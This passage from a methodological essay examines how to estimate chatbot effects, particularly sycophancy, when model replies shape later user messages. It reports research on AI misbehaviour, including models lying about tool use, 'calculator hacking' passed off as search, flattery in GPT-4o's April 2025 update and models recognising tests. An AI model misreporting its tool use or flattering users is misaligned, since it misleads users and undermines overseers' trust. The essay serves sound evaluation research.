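Researchers can keep the conversation coherent by leaving the history unchanged and having the new model write just one reply. OpenAI does this with its own traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They picked user messages at random and had the candidate model reply to each, given the original conversation up to that point. An AI grader then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use.

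*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) compares predicted rates of model behaviours with the rates in real use. OpenAI fixed its predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but made those for earlier models after the fact. Across all these models, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. When a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, simulating deployment predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But over all 20 behaviours, the simulations predicted GPT-5.4's rates no better than assuming they would match the previous model's.

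Williams and colleagues also measured how much the old histories mattered by having GPT-5.4 reply to histories from GPT-5.2's deployment and to histories from its own. In the notation above, this is close to comparing Y(new, M(old)) with Y(new, M(new)), except that both the user's messages and the assistant's earlier replies differ between the two sets of histories. The rates of misbehaviour differed by at most a factor of about 2.5.

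Differences between the test set-up and the live product caused much larger errors. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2.

This is good evidence that old histories can be useful for testing a similar new model, but weaker evidence about sycophantic mirroring, where the user's messages matter more. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists 19 of the behaviours that OpenAI tracks, and sycophancy isn't among them. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are also closely related, so their users may have written in similar ways. A much warmer model could change users' messages more.

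The comparison doesn't isolate the model's effect on users either, because GPT-5.4's histories came from later months, when people may have had different questions. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. They therefore suggest using the most recent conversations. That reduces the error from changes over time, but the conversations still come from users of the old model.

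A new model can also change which conversation histories occur. If it keeps people talking for longer, it will write more late replies than the old logs suggest. Analysts could give long conversations more weight, but the right weight depends on how much longer conversations will get, which the old logs don't show.

OpenAI reports that simulating several turns instead of one didn't meaningfully improve its estimates in early experiments. This may be because the model's influence on later user turns is small for the behaviours OpenAI tracks, or because the simulated turns weren't realistic enough to help.

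Researchers outside the company can use public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll regenerated the last reply in about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT traffic. About 67% of the WildChat conversations had no more than two user turns, so the old model had written at most one reply before the regenerated one. Researchers can't learn much from such short conversations about how a model's influence builds up.

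Another advantage of real histories is that models seldom recognise them as tests. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the regenerated ones and 5.4% of the real ones as evaluations, compared with nearly all of those from traditional tests.

### Can a new model recover from an old one's replies?

To stress-test new models, Anthropic gave them a broad set of real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude may have been sycophantic, and presented the earlier replies as each model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of the conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%.

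These figures are poor, but the same three models did well when another AI model played the user from the start. Their sycophancy scores on that test were 70–85% lower than those of the older Opus 4.1. Both results can hold, because a model that rarely starts flattering people may still be bad at stopping once its earlier replies are full of flattery. Anthropic notes that models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have written. It attributes the poor figures mainly to a trade-off between warmth and pushback, and says that it trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more.

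The 10% figure therefore doesn't estimate how Opus 4.5 behaves in a new conversation. It is more relevant to someone who continues a long chat after an upgrade, because the new model then has the old model's replies in its context.

*EUDAIMONIA* also uses inherited histories to test chatbots against nine requirements, such as not flattering users or claiming human feelings. Sixteen models wrote replies at 541 points in 229 WildChat conversations, always with ChatGPT's original replies in the history. Grok 4.7 did best, failing 20.1% of the checks, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 24.0%.

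Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth place to 11th and Opus 4.6 from sixth to 14th when they continued conversations containing ChatGPT's replies instead of answering only opening messages. They dropped mainly because they flattered users and imitated casual human speech more often. They might have been matching the tone of ChatGPT's replies, or they might do this in any long conversation. The researchers acknowledge that the test doesn't measure how a model's own earlier replies would have changed the conversation, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

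### One message for two models

Arena's side-by-side comparisons create a different problem. A visitor's opening message goes to two anonymous models, and if she writes again before voting, her follow-up also goes to both. Each model's context includes only its own earlier reply, but the visitor has read both replies, so her follow-up to model A depends partly on model B's reply.

Suppose model A contradicts everyone who blames the phone mast. If a visitor pushes back, it gives in 30% of the time, and otherwise it endorses her claim in 5% of its second replies. When the rival also contradicts visitors, 20% of them push back, and model A endorses the claim in

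0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

of its second replies. An agreeable rival encourages visitors to stand their ground, so 60% push back and the figure becomes

0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%

Model A looks twice as sycophantic with the agreeable rival, although it would react to any given message in the same way.

Statisticians call this interference, meaning that the treatment given to one case affects the outcome of another. Pairing models at random doesn't remove it. If every model is paired with the same mix of other models, researchers can fairly compare how they behave in those pairings, but the results may not apply to someone who talks to one model alone. Controlling for the follow-up message doesn't solve the problem either, because the message is a collider, a variable that both first replies affect.

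A vote on the two opening replies avoids all this, because the visitor wrote her message before either model answered. The comparisons that Arena now starts partway through an ordinary chat resemble regenerating the last reply. Both models answer the same history, and a real person judges the result, but one model has already shaped that history.

### Simulated users who become different people

A simulated user can respond to whatever the new model writes, so it seems to supply the missing M(new). The researcher gives a language model a short description, such as "a 30-year-old man", and has it chat with two versions of a chatbot. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison is closer to an observational study than to an experiment, because the simulator may turn the same description into a different person for each version.

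In their example, one health coach discusses exercise in technical detail and another discusses it in general terms. The description of the simulated man omits his fitness level, so the simulator has to fill it in. It learned from text in which serious athletes are more likely to have technical conversations about exercise, so it may play an athlete with the technical coach and a less active man with the other.

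A simulation should capture some changes in the user's messages. A real user might well ask the technical coach more technical questions. But talking to a coach for five minutes can't change whether the user was an athlete beforehand.

In the notation used earlier, let T be the chatbot version and U everything the description leaves open. Random assignment balances U between groups of real people, but in a simulation U can depend on T, so a trait that should be fixed before the treatment becomes a post-treatment variable. Lin and colleagues show that

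true effect = observed effect − selection bias

where selection bias is the average difference in outcomes that comes only from the simulator playing different people.

Suppose 80% of athletes and 40% of other people are satisfied with a coach, whichever coach they get. If the simulator plays an athlete in 75% of conversations with the technical coach and 25% of conversations with the general coach, satisfaction is 70% for the technical coach and 50% for the general coach. The observed 20-point effect is entirely selection bias.

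### Testing for drift with negative controls

Lin and colleagues detect this drift with negative control outcomes, which the treatment can't change. A good negative control also depends on the unstated traits that might be drifting. For example, a chatbot's opinion of a film can't change a viewer's race. If simulated users report different races after hearing different opinions, the opinions have changed which people the simulator represents.

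The researchers measured the difference with the total variation distance. If Z is the answer to a negative control question and L is the description, then

TVD = ½ Σ_z |P(Z = z | T = 1, L) − P(Z = z | T = 0, L)|

The distance is 0 if the answers have the same distribution under both treatments and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Suppose a simulated user claims to be a Republican in 18 of 30 conversations with one chatbot and 9 of 30 with another, and a Democrat in the rest. The distance is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

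They ran three experiments with six language models as simulators. In one, simulated users read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then gave their own view. In the other two, the simulated users talked to a chatbot instructed to be positive or negative about a particular book or film, then rated how likely they were to read or watch it. Each experiment used 100 personas, described only by age and sex, with 30 trials per persona under each condition. Gemini 3 Flash had only 10 personas and five trials because of the computing it required.

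After each conversation, the researchers asked about things such as race, citizenship and political party. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that one answer couldn't influence another.

For most models, the simulated populations differed substantially between conditions. The small model Gemma-3-4B drifted most in the border security experiment, but both it and GPT-OSS-20B hardly drifted in the film experiment. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger models drift more because they are better at inferring a person from context. The film results fit this explanation, but Gemma-3-4B's border security results don't.

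Some of the measured distance comes from chance rather than drift. With 30 trials per condition and a question that splits answers evenly between two options, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.10. With five trials it produces about 0.25, which makes the Gemini results harder to interpret. Some of the negative controls in the border security experiment are also doubtful, because they measured views on terrorism and gun violence, which a statement about national security might change in real people too. Race and citizenship are safer controls, but they may not reveal drift in other traits, such as how easily a person is persuaded.

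### Adding detail to the description

To reduce drift, Lin and colleagues added details to the personas so that the simulator had less to make up. After the conversations, they asked the simulated users more about themselves, pooled the answers from both conditions, and picked one at random for each persona. They added it to the persona's description and reran the conversations, so that both chatbots talked to a user with the same income, for example. They repeated this with two new details at a time.

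The first details added were region, income, education and marital status, the kind researchers usually include in such descriptions. In the border security experiment, adding them increased the drift for several models, including Gemma-3 and Qwen3. This can happen because fixing some confounders but not others may increase bias. Adding religion and religious attendance seemed to reduce the drift for many models in all three experiments. Questions related to the topic, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants, usually reduced it further.

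The estimated effects of the statements and chatbots also changed as the researchers added the first details, then levelled off. This suggests that drift had been distorting the original estimates. The final estimates could still be wrong, because details the researchers left out could differ between conditions.

The method barely changed GPT-OSS-20B's drift in the book and film experiments. A model may also fail to follow a detail in its instructions, or stop following it partway through, so writing "low income" in a prompt isn't the same as selecting people with low incomes. And even when the two simulated groups become more alike, they may become less like the population the researcher wanted to study. Lin and colleagues found that some traits became more or less common overall as they added details.

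### Why an opening violation predicts later ones

*EUDAIMONIA* also includes a test with a simulated user. The researchers took 90 opening messages, with one reply to each from each of three models, and continued the resulting 270 conversations for three more exchanges. A small language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, wrote the user's later messages.

When the first reply violated a requirement, the violation rate for that requirement stayed roughly constant over the next three replies (69.1%, 67.4% and 67.5%). When the first reply met the requirement, the rate rose from 25.6% in the second reply to 31.5% in the fourth. At least one of the three later replies violated the requirement in 82.4% of the cases where the first reply had violated it, and in 45.9% of the cases where the first reply had met it.

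The first reply in a conversation isn't randomly assigned, and the opening message affects every reply, so a bad first reply can be followed by more bad replies without causing them. For example, if a user opens by declaring love for the chatbot, it may keep replying affectionately whatever its first reply was.

Suppose half the opening messages are provocative and half are mild. Each reply has an 80% chance of a violation after a provocative opening and a 20% chance after a mild one, regardless of any earlier reply. Of the conversations with an opening violation, 80% then began with a provocative message. The violation rate in each of their later replies is

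0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%

After a clean first reply, the same calculation gives 32%. This simple model closely matches the reported rates, even though its first reply has no effect on the later ones. The real first replies may still have affected later ones, but we can't tell from these figures. The researchers write only that an opening violation predicts later ones.

Drift could add to the association because the simulator had no description of the user and was given only the conversation so far, including the model's first reply. If that reply was affectionate, the simulator may have played a lonelier person, whose messages then drew out more affection. So even if the researchers had randomly assigned clean and affectionate first replies to the same opening message, part of the difference in later violations could have come from the simulator playing different people.

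## Designs and checks that avoid the error

The simplest valid analysis compares everyone assigned to one model version with everyone assigned to another, whatever they went on to write. In the example of 2,000 conversations about the phone mast, this comparison gave the correct answer of 18 points without any data on users' initial conviction or later messages. An analyst can make the estimate more precise by adjusting for anything that predates the first reply, such as a user's age. This includes the user's opening message if the model version could not have influenced it.

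If the company assigned users rather than single conversations to each version, the analyst should compute a rate for each user and then average across users. Suppose 100 users get each version, half of them strongly convinced about the mast. With either version, convinced users bring up the mast in 60% of their conversations and the others in 20%. Everyone has one conversation with the ordinary version. With the agreeable version, convinced users come back and have three each, while the others still have one. The mast then comes up in 40 of 100 conversations with the ordinary version and 100 of 200 with the agreeable one. The average per user is 40% for both versions. The share of conversations that mention the mast rises from 40% to 50% only because the agreeable version led convinced users to come back more often.

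Random assignment can't make up for a poorly chosen outcome. Before releasing an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and people seemed to like the new version. But the metrics didn't track sycophancy in enough detail, so OpenAI released a model that flattered people and validated their doubts and anger.

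Even with a good outcome measure, comparing assigned groups doesn't show which replies made the difference, or whether agreement mattered more than warmth or length. Fresh and Shin argue against stopping at that comparison because researchers' theories are usually about these features of replies. They also expect researchers to keep making claims about tone and content even when the design doesn't support them, so they would prefer that researchers state their assumptions. A company that wants to know what to change in a version therefore needs one of the designs below.

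### Randomising a reply partway through

To learn the effect of a particular reply, a researcher can toss the coin at that turn. In Fresh and Shin's version of this design, the conversation runs until it reaches an eligible point. The researcher then draws the next reply at random, with probabilities that may depend on the history so far. If Q_t = 1 marks an eligible conversation, the design estimates

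E[Y(H_t, a) − Y(H_t, a′) | Q_t = 1]

which is the effect of reply a instead of a′ at the points where the researcher intervened.

In the earlier example with two replies, each agreement added 10 points to a user's chance of ending up with the false belief. Of the 2,000 users, 1,000 doubled down after the first reply, 700 of them after an agreement. Suppose the researcher tosses a coin for each of those 1,000 to decide whether the second reply agrees. Of the 500 who get an agreement, 310 end up with the false belief, compared with 260 of the other 500. The 10-point difference is correct, even though the researcher selected people by a later user turn and did not know their initial conviction. The selection does not bias this comparison because users doubled down before the second coin toss, but it would still bias a comparison of first replies.

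Fresh and Shin caution that, even with this design, it is a strong assumption that the history accounts for all confounding. That seems too pessimistic for the randomised turn itself, because the researcher sets the assignment probabilities. Their other concerns are harder to avoid. The result applies only to the kinds of history at which the researcher intervened, and agreeing and disagreeing replies differ in other ways besides agreement.

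Averages over different histories also need care because they depend on the mix of histories. Suppose a second agreement adds 20 points to belief after a tentative message and 5 after a firm one. The average effect is 15.5 points if 30% of users write firmly, as with the ordinary chatbot, and 9.5 points if 70% do, as with the sycophantic one. A researcher who ran the same trial on both versions might conclude that agreement is less harmful when it comes from the sycophantic one, even though only the mix of messages differs.

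Some trials randomise the same person repeatedly. A sequential multiple assignment randomised trial has a few decision points, and the options at each may depend on how the person responded to the previous treatment. Researchers usually use it to find the best sequence of treatments. A micro-randomised trial, a design from research on health apps, may randomise a person dozens or hundreds of times, usually to measure how each treatment affects what the person does shortly afterwards. A trial of this kind on a chatbot could show whether an agreeing reply makes the user's next message firmer.

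These trials are less suited to studying long runs of identical replies, which seldom arise by chance. One more agreeing reply may also affect a user who has seen only agreement differently from a user in a trial where half the replies disagreed. A researcher interested in constant agreement should therefore assign some users to a chatbot that always agrees and others to one that never does.

### Limiting what either side can write

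A researcher can make histories comparable by restricting what both the chatbot and the user can say. Fresh and Shin describe protocols in which each message comes from a finite set, which may depend on the conversation so far. If a chatbot has two possible replies at each turn and the user answers with one of three buttons, each exchange can go six ways, so there are 6³ = 216 possible histories after three exchanges. A study with 10,000 conversations would average about 46 conversations per history. If only the chatbot were restricted, users' free text would still make nearly every history unique.

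Fixed replies also give the researcher control over wording. She could write ten agreeing and ten disagreeing replies, match them for length and warmth, and pick among them at random. A difference in outcomes between the two sets would then be less likely to come from the quirks of one reply. Some differences between the sets are hard to remove, since a reply that disagrees usually has to give reasons.

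Restricting users' replies makes the conversation less realistic. A woman who can only press "I'm sure", "I'm not sure" or "Tell me more" can't write that the mast is ruining her health and nobody believes her, which may be the message that draws out the chatbot's worst responses. Fresh and Shin ask whether an exchange without freedom of expression is still a conversation. Restricted replies are probably most useful for studying short exchanges, or chatbots that already offer suggested answers.

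### Using the version as an instrument

Sometimes a researcher has randomised only the version but wants the effect of a feature, such as the number of agreeing replies. She can treat assignment as an instrument, meaning something random that changes the feature and affects the outcome in no other way. The estimate is

effect per agreement = (difference in outcome between versions) / (difference in agreements between versions)

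Suppose the sycophantic version raises belief by 18 points and increases the average number of agreeing replies from two to four. Dividing the 18 points by the two extra agreeing replies gives an estimate of 9 points per agreement. The calculation compares whole randomised groups, so it avoids comparing users who drew out many agreements with users who drew out few.

It depends on the exclusion assumption, which requires the version to affect belief only through the number of agreements. A sycophantic version probably writes warmer and longer replies too. Suppose each agreement really adds 5 points, so two extra agreements account for 10 of the 18, and warmth and length account for the other 8. The formula credits agreement with all 18. In general, if each agreement has the same effect on everyone,

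estimate = true effect per agreement + (effect by other routes) / (change in agreements)

which here is 5 + 8/2 = 9. If the version had added only half an agreement on average, the estimate would be 5 + 8/0.5 = 21 points. A small change in the feature therefore magnifies the error.

Controlling for warmth and length doesn't fix this, because both arise after assignment and depend partly on the user. It is better to randomise more versions, so that some change warmth without changing agreement and others do the reverse. Fresh and Shin note that a study needs enough instruments for all the features that matter. This is hard to achieve because an instruction to agree more often will probably change the tone as well, and nobody can list every feature that affects belief.

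The method also requires the version to change the feature in the same direction for every user it affects. This may not hold for agreements, because a user might leave satisfied after a single agreement from the agreeable chatbot but argue with the blunt one until it agreed three times. Even if the requirement holds, the estimate covers only users whose conversations the version changed. In Fresh and Shin's example of the rude chatbot, it covers the troll but not the therapist.

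Given these problems, a researcher should report the 18-point difference between versions first. It remains valid if the instrument fails.

### When users choose their own model

When people choose their own chatbot, the resulting logs lack random assignment. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) examines what such logs can contribute when an unrecorded user trait affects both the choice of model and the outcome. It proposes combining the logs with an experiment that provides unbiased outcome scores and with simulated outputs from each model for the same context. The experiment and the simulated outputs are enough to determine how each model would perform, and the logs only make the estimates more precise.

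That result assumes that the trait doesn't affect the output once the context and model are fixed, which is reasonable if the recorded context is the model's complete input. It also assumes that the model affects the outcome only through its output, which is false if people trust an answer more because they know it came from an expensive model. A small randomised study can therefore be more useful than millions of additional logs.

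### Comparing users before and after an update

Companies often replace a model for everyone at once, so there is no control group. An analyst can still compare the days before and after the update. Users don't choose the date, which removes one source of confounding, but several others remain.

A change in who uses the product can distort a comparison of conversations before and after an update. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Changes in the user population were about three times as large as changes within individuals, mainly because new users differed from earlier ones. An analyst can guard against this by studying only people who were active before the update and counting all of them afterwards, including those who stop using the product. Keeping only people who were active both before and after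 would be another post-treatment filter.

Chance can also produce what looks like a real change. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) examined 47 weeks of visits from ChatGPT to a set of web pages, before and after an effort to increase those visits. A regression estimated a sudden 1.82-fold jump at the expected date, with p = 0.001. But repeating the analysis with various false, earlier dates produced jumps almost as large or larger, and the p-value rose to 0.16. Studies of model updates should include this placebo-date check.

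A measured outcome may change only because text length changed. An earlier version of *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) reported that Reddit comments became more alike after ChatGPT's launch. In conservative groups, the measured similarity had risen because comments got shorter, and after a correction there was no sustained change at the launch. In chatbot logs, a new model can itself change how much people write, so controlling for message length would remove part of the model's effect. A measure that doesn't depend on length is safer, such as one that compares text samples of equal size.

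Analysts also need to know when the model changed. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) found sudden, lasting shifts in models' answers on three dates. A known update to GPT-4o explained the 2 October shift. The 3 September shift appeared in several GPT and Claude models at once and matched no known update.

### The lock-in study

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) used model updates to test for a suspected feedback loop in which models learn people's views from data and repeat them to users, making opinions less varied over time. They used a year of WildChat data, with 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users.

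The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends and broad ones near the root. Their main measure, lineage diversity, is 0 if all the concepts are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. They applied it to the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion. They then used a regression kink design, fitting one curve to the period before each update and another to the period after it, to test whether the slope changed on the day WildChat switched versions.

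On the main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three updates that could be tested (p < 0.05 each). For the last GPT-3.5 Turbo update, however, only two of six measures showed a significant downturn, and one pointed in the opposite direction. Over the year, diversity fell among GPT-4 conversations and rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo ones.

The design assumes that other influences change smoothly around the update. Qiu and colleagues say that rival companies' releases didn't coincide with these dates, but accept that other events might have. Different users gradually arriving after an update could also change the trend. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat greatly over-represents heavy, skilled users and contains a lot of automated traffic, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as free of self-selection bias. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated, which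 deals with only part of this problem.

A second analysis checked whether individuals had changed, using the most active 1% of users. After each update, diversity was lower on all six measures, but significantly so on only two. The result on the main measure came from 181 users and had p = 0.07. This regression controlled for each user's average number of turns, conversation length and prompt length. A new model could change all three, as well as who became a heavy user, so the check itself conditions on post-treatment variables.

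Even a clean break at each update would support only part of the hypothesis, that switching versions changed what people wrote. The new versions differed from the old ones in many ways besides being trained on more recent human opinions, so the break couldn't be attributed to that training alone. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they don't know why the drops occurred. They recommend randomised trials, which AI companies are best placed to run.

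### Comparing users on the same version

Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, proposes a way around everything else that happens at a launch, such as marketing, press coverage and seasonal demand. Tribbia, who works at Google, starts from the fact that an update rarely improves every skill equally. If coding improves a lot and creative writing only a little, programmers experience a bigger improvement than novelists on the same day. The method gives each user a quality score,

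Q = Σ_c w_c q_c

where w_c is the share of her earlier use that went to task c, and q_c is the current version's quality at that task. It then subtracts the average score for that version and compares users within it. Anything that affects all users of a version equally, such as an advertising campaign, drops out.

The shares come from the first seven weeks and stay frozen afterwards. If the analyst kept updating them, users who moved towards the improved tasks would carry the version's influence into their own scores. Tribbia tested how much this matters on simulated data with 100,000 users, 26 weeks and three versions. The true effect of quality on whether people used the product was 1.0, on a log-odds scale:

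| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Frozen shares, comparing users within a version | 0.87 |
| Shares updated as users change tasks | 0.62 |
| No adjustment for version | 0.63 |

The frozen shares do better because they predate the later versions. They still fall short because a few weeks of use measures someone's habits imprecisely, and with only three weeks the estimate drops to 0.79. Tribbia corrects for this noise by dividing by a reliability of 0.861, which brings a version of the main estimate to 1.02. The same correction made the estimates for two other outcomes worse. For example, it raised the estimated effect on session length from 0.396 to 0.459, when the true value was 0.4.

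The correction also has a post-treatment problem. Tribbia calculates the reliability by comparing users' early task shares with their shares under later versions. If a new version leads people to change tasks, the reliability looks too low and the correction becomes too large. The paper advises practitioners to compare two halves of the early period instead, which avoids this problem.

A larger concern is that programmers and novelists may not be comparable. The method assumes that, after adjusting for subscription type and earlier engagement, people's choice of tasks is unrelated to how their use would have changed anyway. This assumption could fail if, for example, programmers start using a chatbot more because their employers expect it. The simulation shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but Tribbia has yet to apply it to real users.

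The idea could suit a study of sycophancy if an update made a chatbot much more agreeable about health but hardly changed its answers about code. The analyst would compare people who had mostly asked about health with people who had mostly asked about code. If the update made the chatbot equally more agreeable about everything, subtracting the version average would remove that change, and the method couldn't measure its effect.

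### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update looks like a promising natural experiment because the company reversed it within days. OpenAI rolled out the update from Thursday 24 April to Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update prominently, so few users would have changed their behaviour in advance. An effect of the update should appear at the end of that week and fade after the rollback, and few other causes would produce that pattern.

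No published study appears to have used the episode in this way. The closest is probably *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), in which Dai, Garcia and colleagues analysed 137,154 Reddit posts from December 2022 to November 2025. They found that posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or using it for mental health support, began to rise soon after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Their model allowed trends to change only on the dates of twelve major releases, so it would assign a change with another cause to one of those dates. They say they did not run a full interrupted time series analysis, which could support causal claims under strong assumptions. Posts also reflect what people find worth posting, which may differ from how they use the product.

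The April update would be difficult to analyze. The sycophantic model was fully in place for only about three days, and two of those fell on a weekend, so the analyst would need to compare those two with other weekends. Once complaints spread, some people probably provoked the model to see what it would say. The update combined changes to memory, user feedback and the freshness of data, so the analyst can't isolate the effect of any one change. The system prompt changed too. Fortune (2025) quotes an outside user's copies, in which an instruction against "sycophantic flattery" replaced one to match the user's "vibe". The Sunday evening patch changed the prompt before the model was rolled back, so the analyst should treat the hours between the patch and the rollback separately.

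Outside researchers also lack the data. WildChat runs to July 2025, but Hicke and Tomlinson discard everything from September 2024 on because of automated traffic, and WildChat's users reached GPT models through a separate site. Researchers cannot easily recreate the replies either. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that OpenAI never released a dated copy of the later GPT-4o, and that the most recent fixed version is from November 2024.

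If OpenAI kept the conversations from its A/B test, it could score them for sycophancy and compare everyone assigned to each version. This may be better than the natural experiment because the weekend, the publicity and the patch would not distort the comparison.

### When to ask users what they believe

Many studies examine whether a chatbot affects convinced and doubtful users differently, which requires measuring users' starting belief. Asking about it before the chat may change how they respond to the chatbot, but if researchers ask afterwards how sure users had been, the answers may reflect the chatbot's effect. Blackwell and colleagues compare these two designs with a third, which randomizes when each person gets the question.

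If everyone answers the question after treatment, the comparison of all assigned users is still free of priming. If everyone answers it before treatment, Blackwell and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, the unprimed effect within a group could be anywhere from −100 to +100 percentage points, because the question might have changed everyone's response. Assuming that priming can only push responses in one direction narrows this range.

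Their example is an experiment in Kenya by Horowitz and Klaus, who tested whether campaign speeches about land rights appealed more to people who felt insecure about their own land. The researchers asked 188 people about their land before the speech and 187 after it. Simple estimates suggested that the speech's effect was 25 to 50 points larger among insecure people, but these estimates were statistically significant only when the people asked before and after the speech were combined. Combining them increases precision without removing either bias.

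Priming effects may often be small. Blackwell and colleagues cite two sets of survey experiments in which the timing of such questions made little difference, though they warn against assuming that this holds everywhere. It may not hold for conversations with chatbots, because someone who has just told a survey that she blames the mast may be more likely to say so to the chatbot, which may then mirror her view.

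Randomising the timing gives a researcher only a rough test for this. Suppose the sycophantic version raises belief by 18 points among people asked afterwards and 24 among people asked beforehand. With 2,000 users split evenly four ways, the 6-point gap has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so it could easily be chance. A good compromise is to ask about the mast a few weeks before the chat, among questions on other subjects. This reduces the risk of priming but doesn't eliminate it, because some priming effects have lasted for weeks. The final belief is the outcome, so it always has to be measured after the chat.

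### Choosing an analysis for sycophantic mirroring

A study of mirroring needs a measure that separates it from ordinary agreement. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) counts the considerations a chatbot gives for and against the user's initial leaning. It applied this count to the first replies of 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. First replies are a good choice because later user turns cannot affect them. But a model may support a user's leaning because that leaning is right. If users lean both ways in equal numbers on the same question, the model's own opinion roughly cancels out.

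Researchers can also vary the user's stance directly. Suppose one version blames the mast 40% of the time when the user does and 30% when she asks a neutral question, while for another version the rates are 35% and 10%. The second version endorses the claim less often but mirrors the user more, because her stance shifts its rate by 25 points, compared with 10 for the first.

With that measure, or with users' beliefs as the outcome, the right analysis depends on the question:

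| Question | May condition on | May not condition on | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect of a version | Anything that predates assignment; the opening message, if the version could not have shaped it | Later user turns, conversation length, ratings, labels from the whole transcript | Compare everyone as assigned |
| Effect of one reply | The full history before that reply, including the fact that the conversation got that far | Anything after that reply | Randomise the reply at that turn; in logs, compare different replies to the same complete input |
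| Effect of a run of replies | The history before each reply, but only when modelling that reply or its effect | User turns between the replies, as ordinary controls | Randomise each reply or the whole policy; in logs, use the g-formula or weighting |
| Effect that doesn't pass through the user's later messages | Those messages, together with every common cause of the messages and the outcome | The messages alone, if a common cause is missing | For model behaviour, give each version the same history; for beliefs, use sequential g-estimation |

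The same later message appears in different columns because its status depends on when the treatment happened. Readers can check an analysis only if a paper gives them that timing, so it should report:

- when the researchers measured each variable, relative to the reply or version under study, and which messages a person or AI judge had read when assigning each label;
- what was randomised, at which point, and with what probabilities;
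- the exact model version, system prompt, settings and memory behind each reply, or which of these are unknown;
- how many users started with each version, and how many remained after each filter;
- the estimate without any post-treatment controls, next to any estimate that uses them;
- for a comparison around an update, the hour of the switch, everything else that changed at about the same time, and the results for placebo dates.
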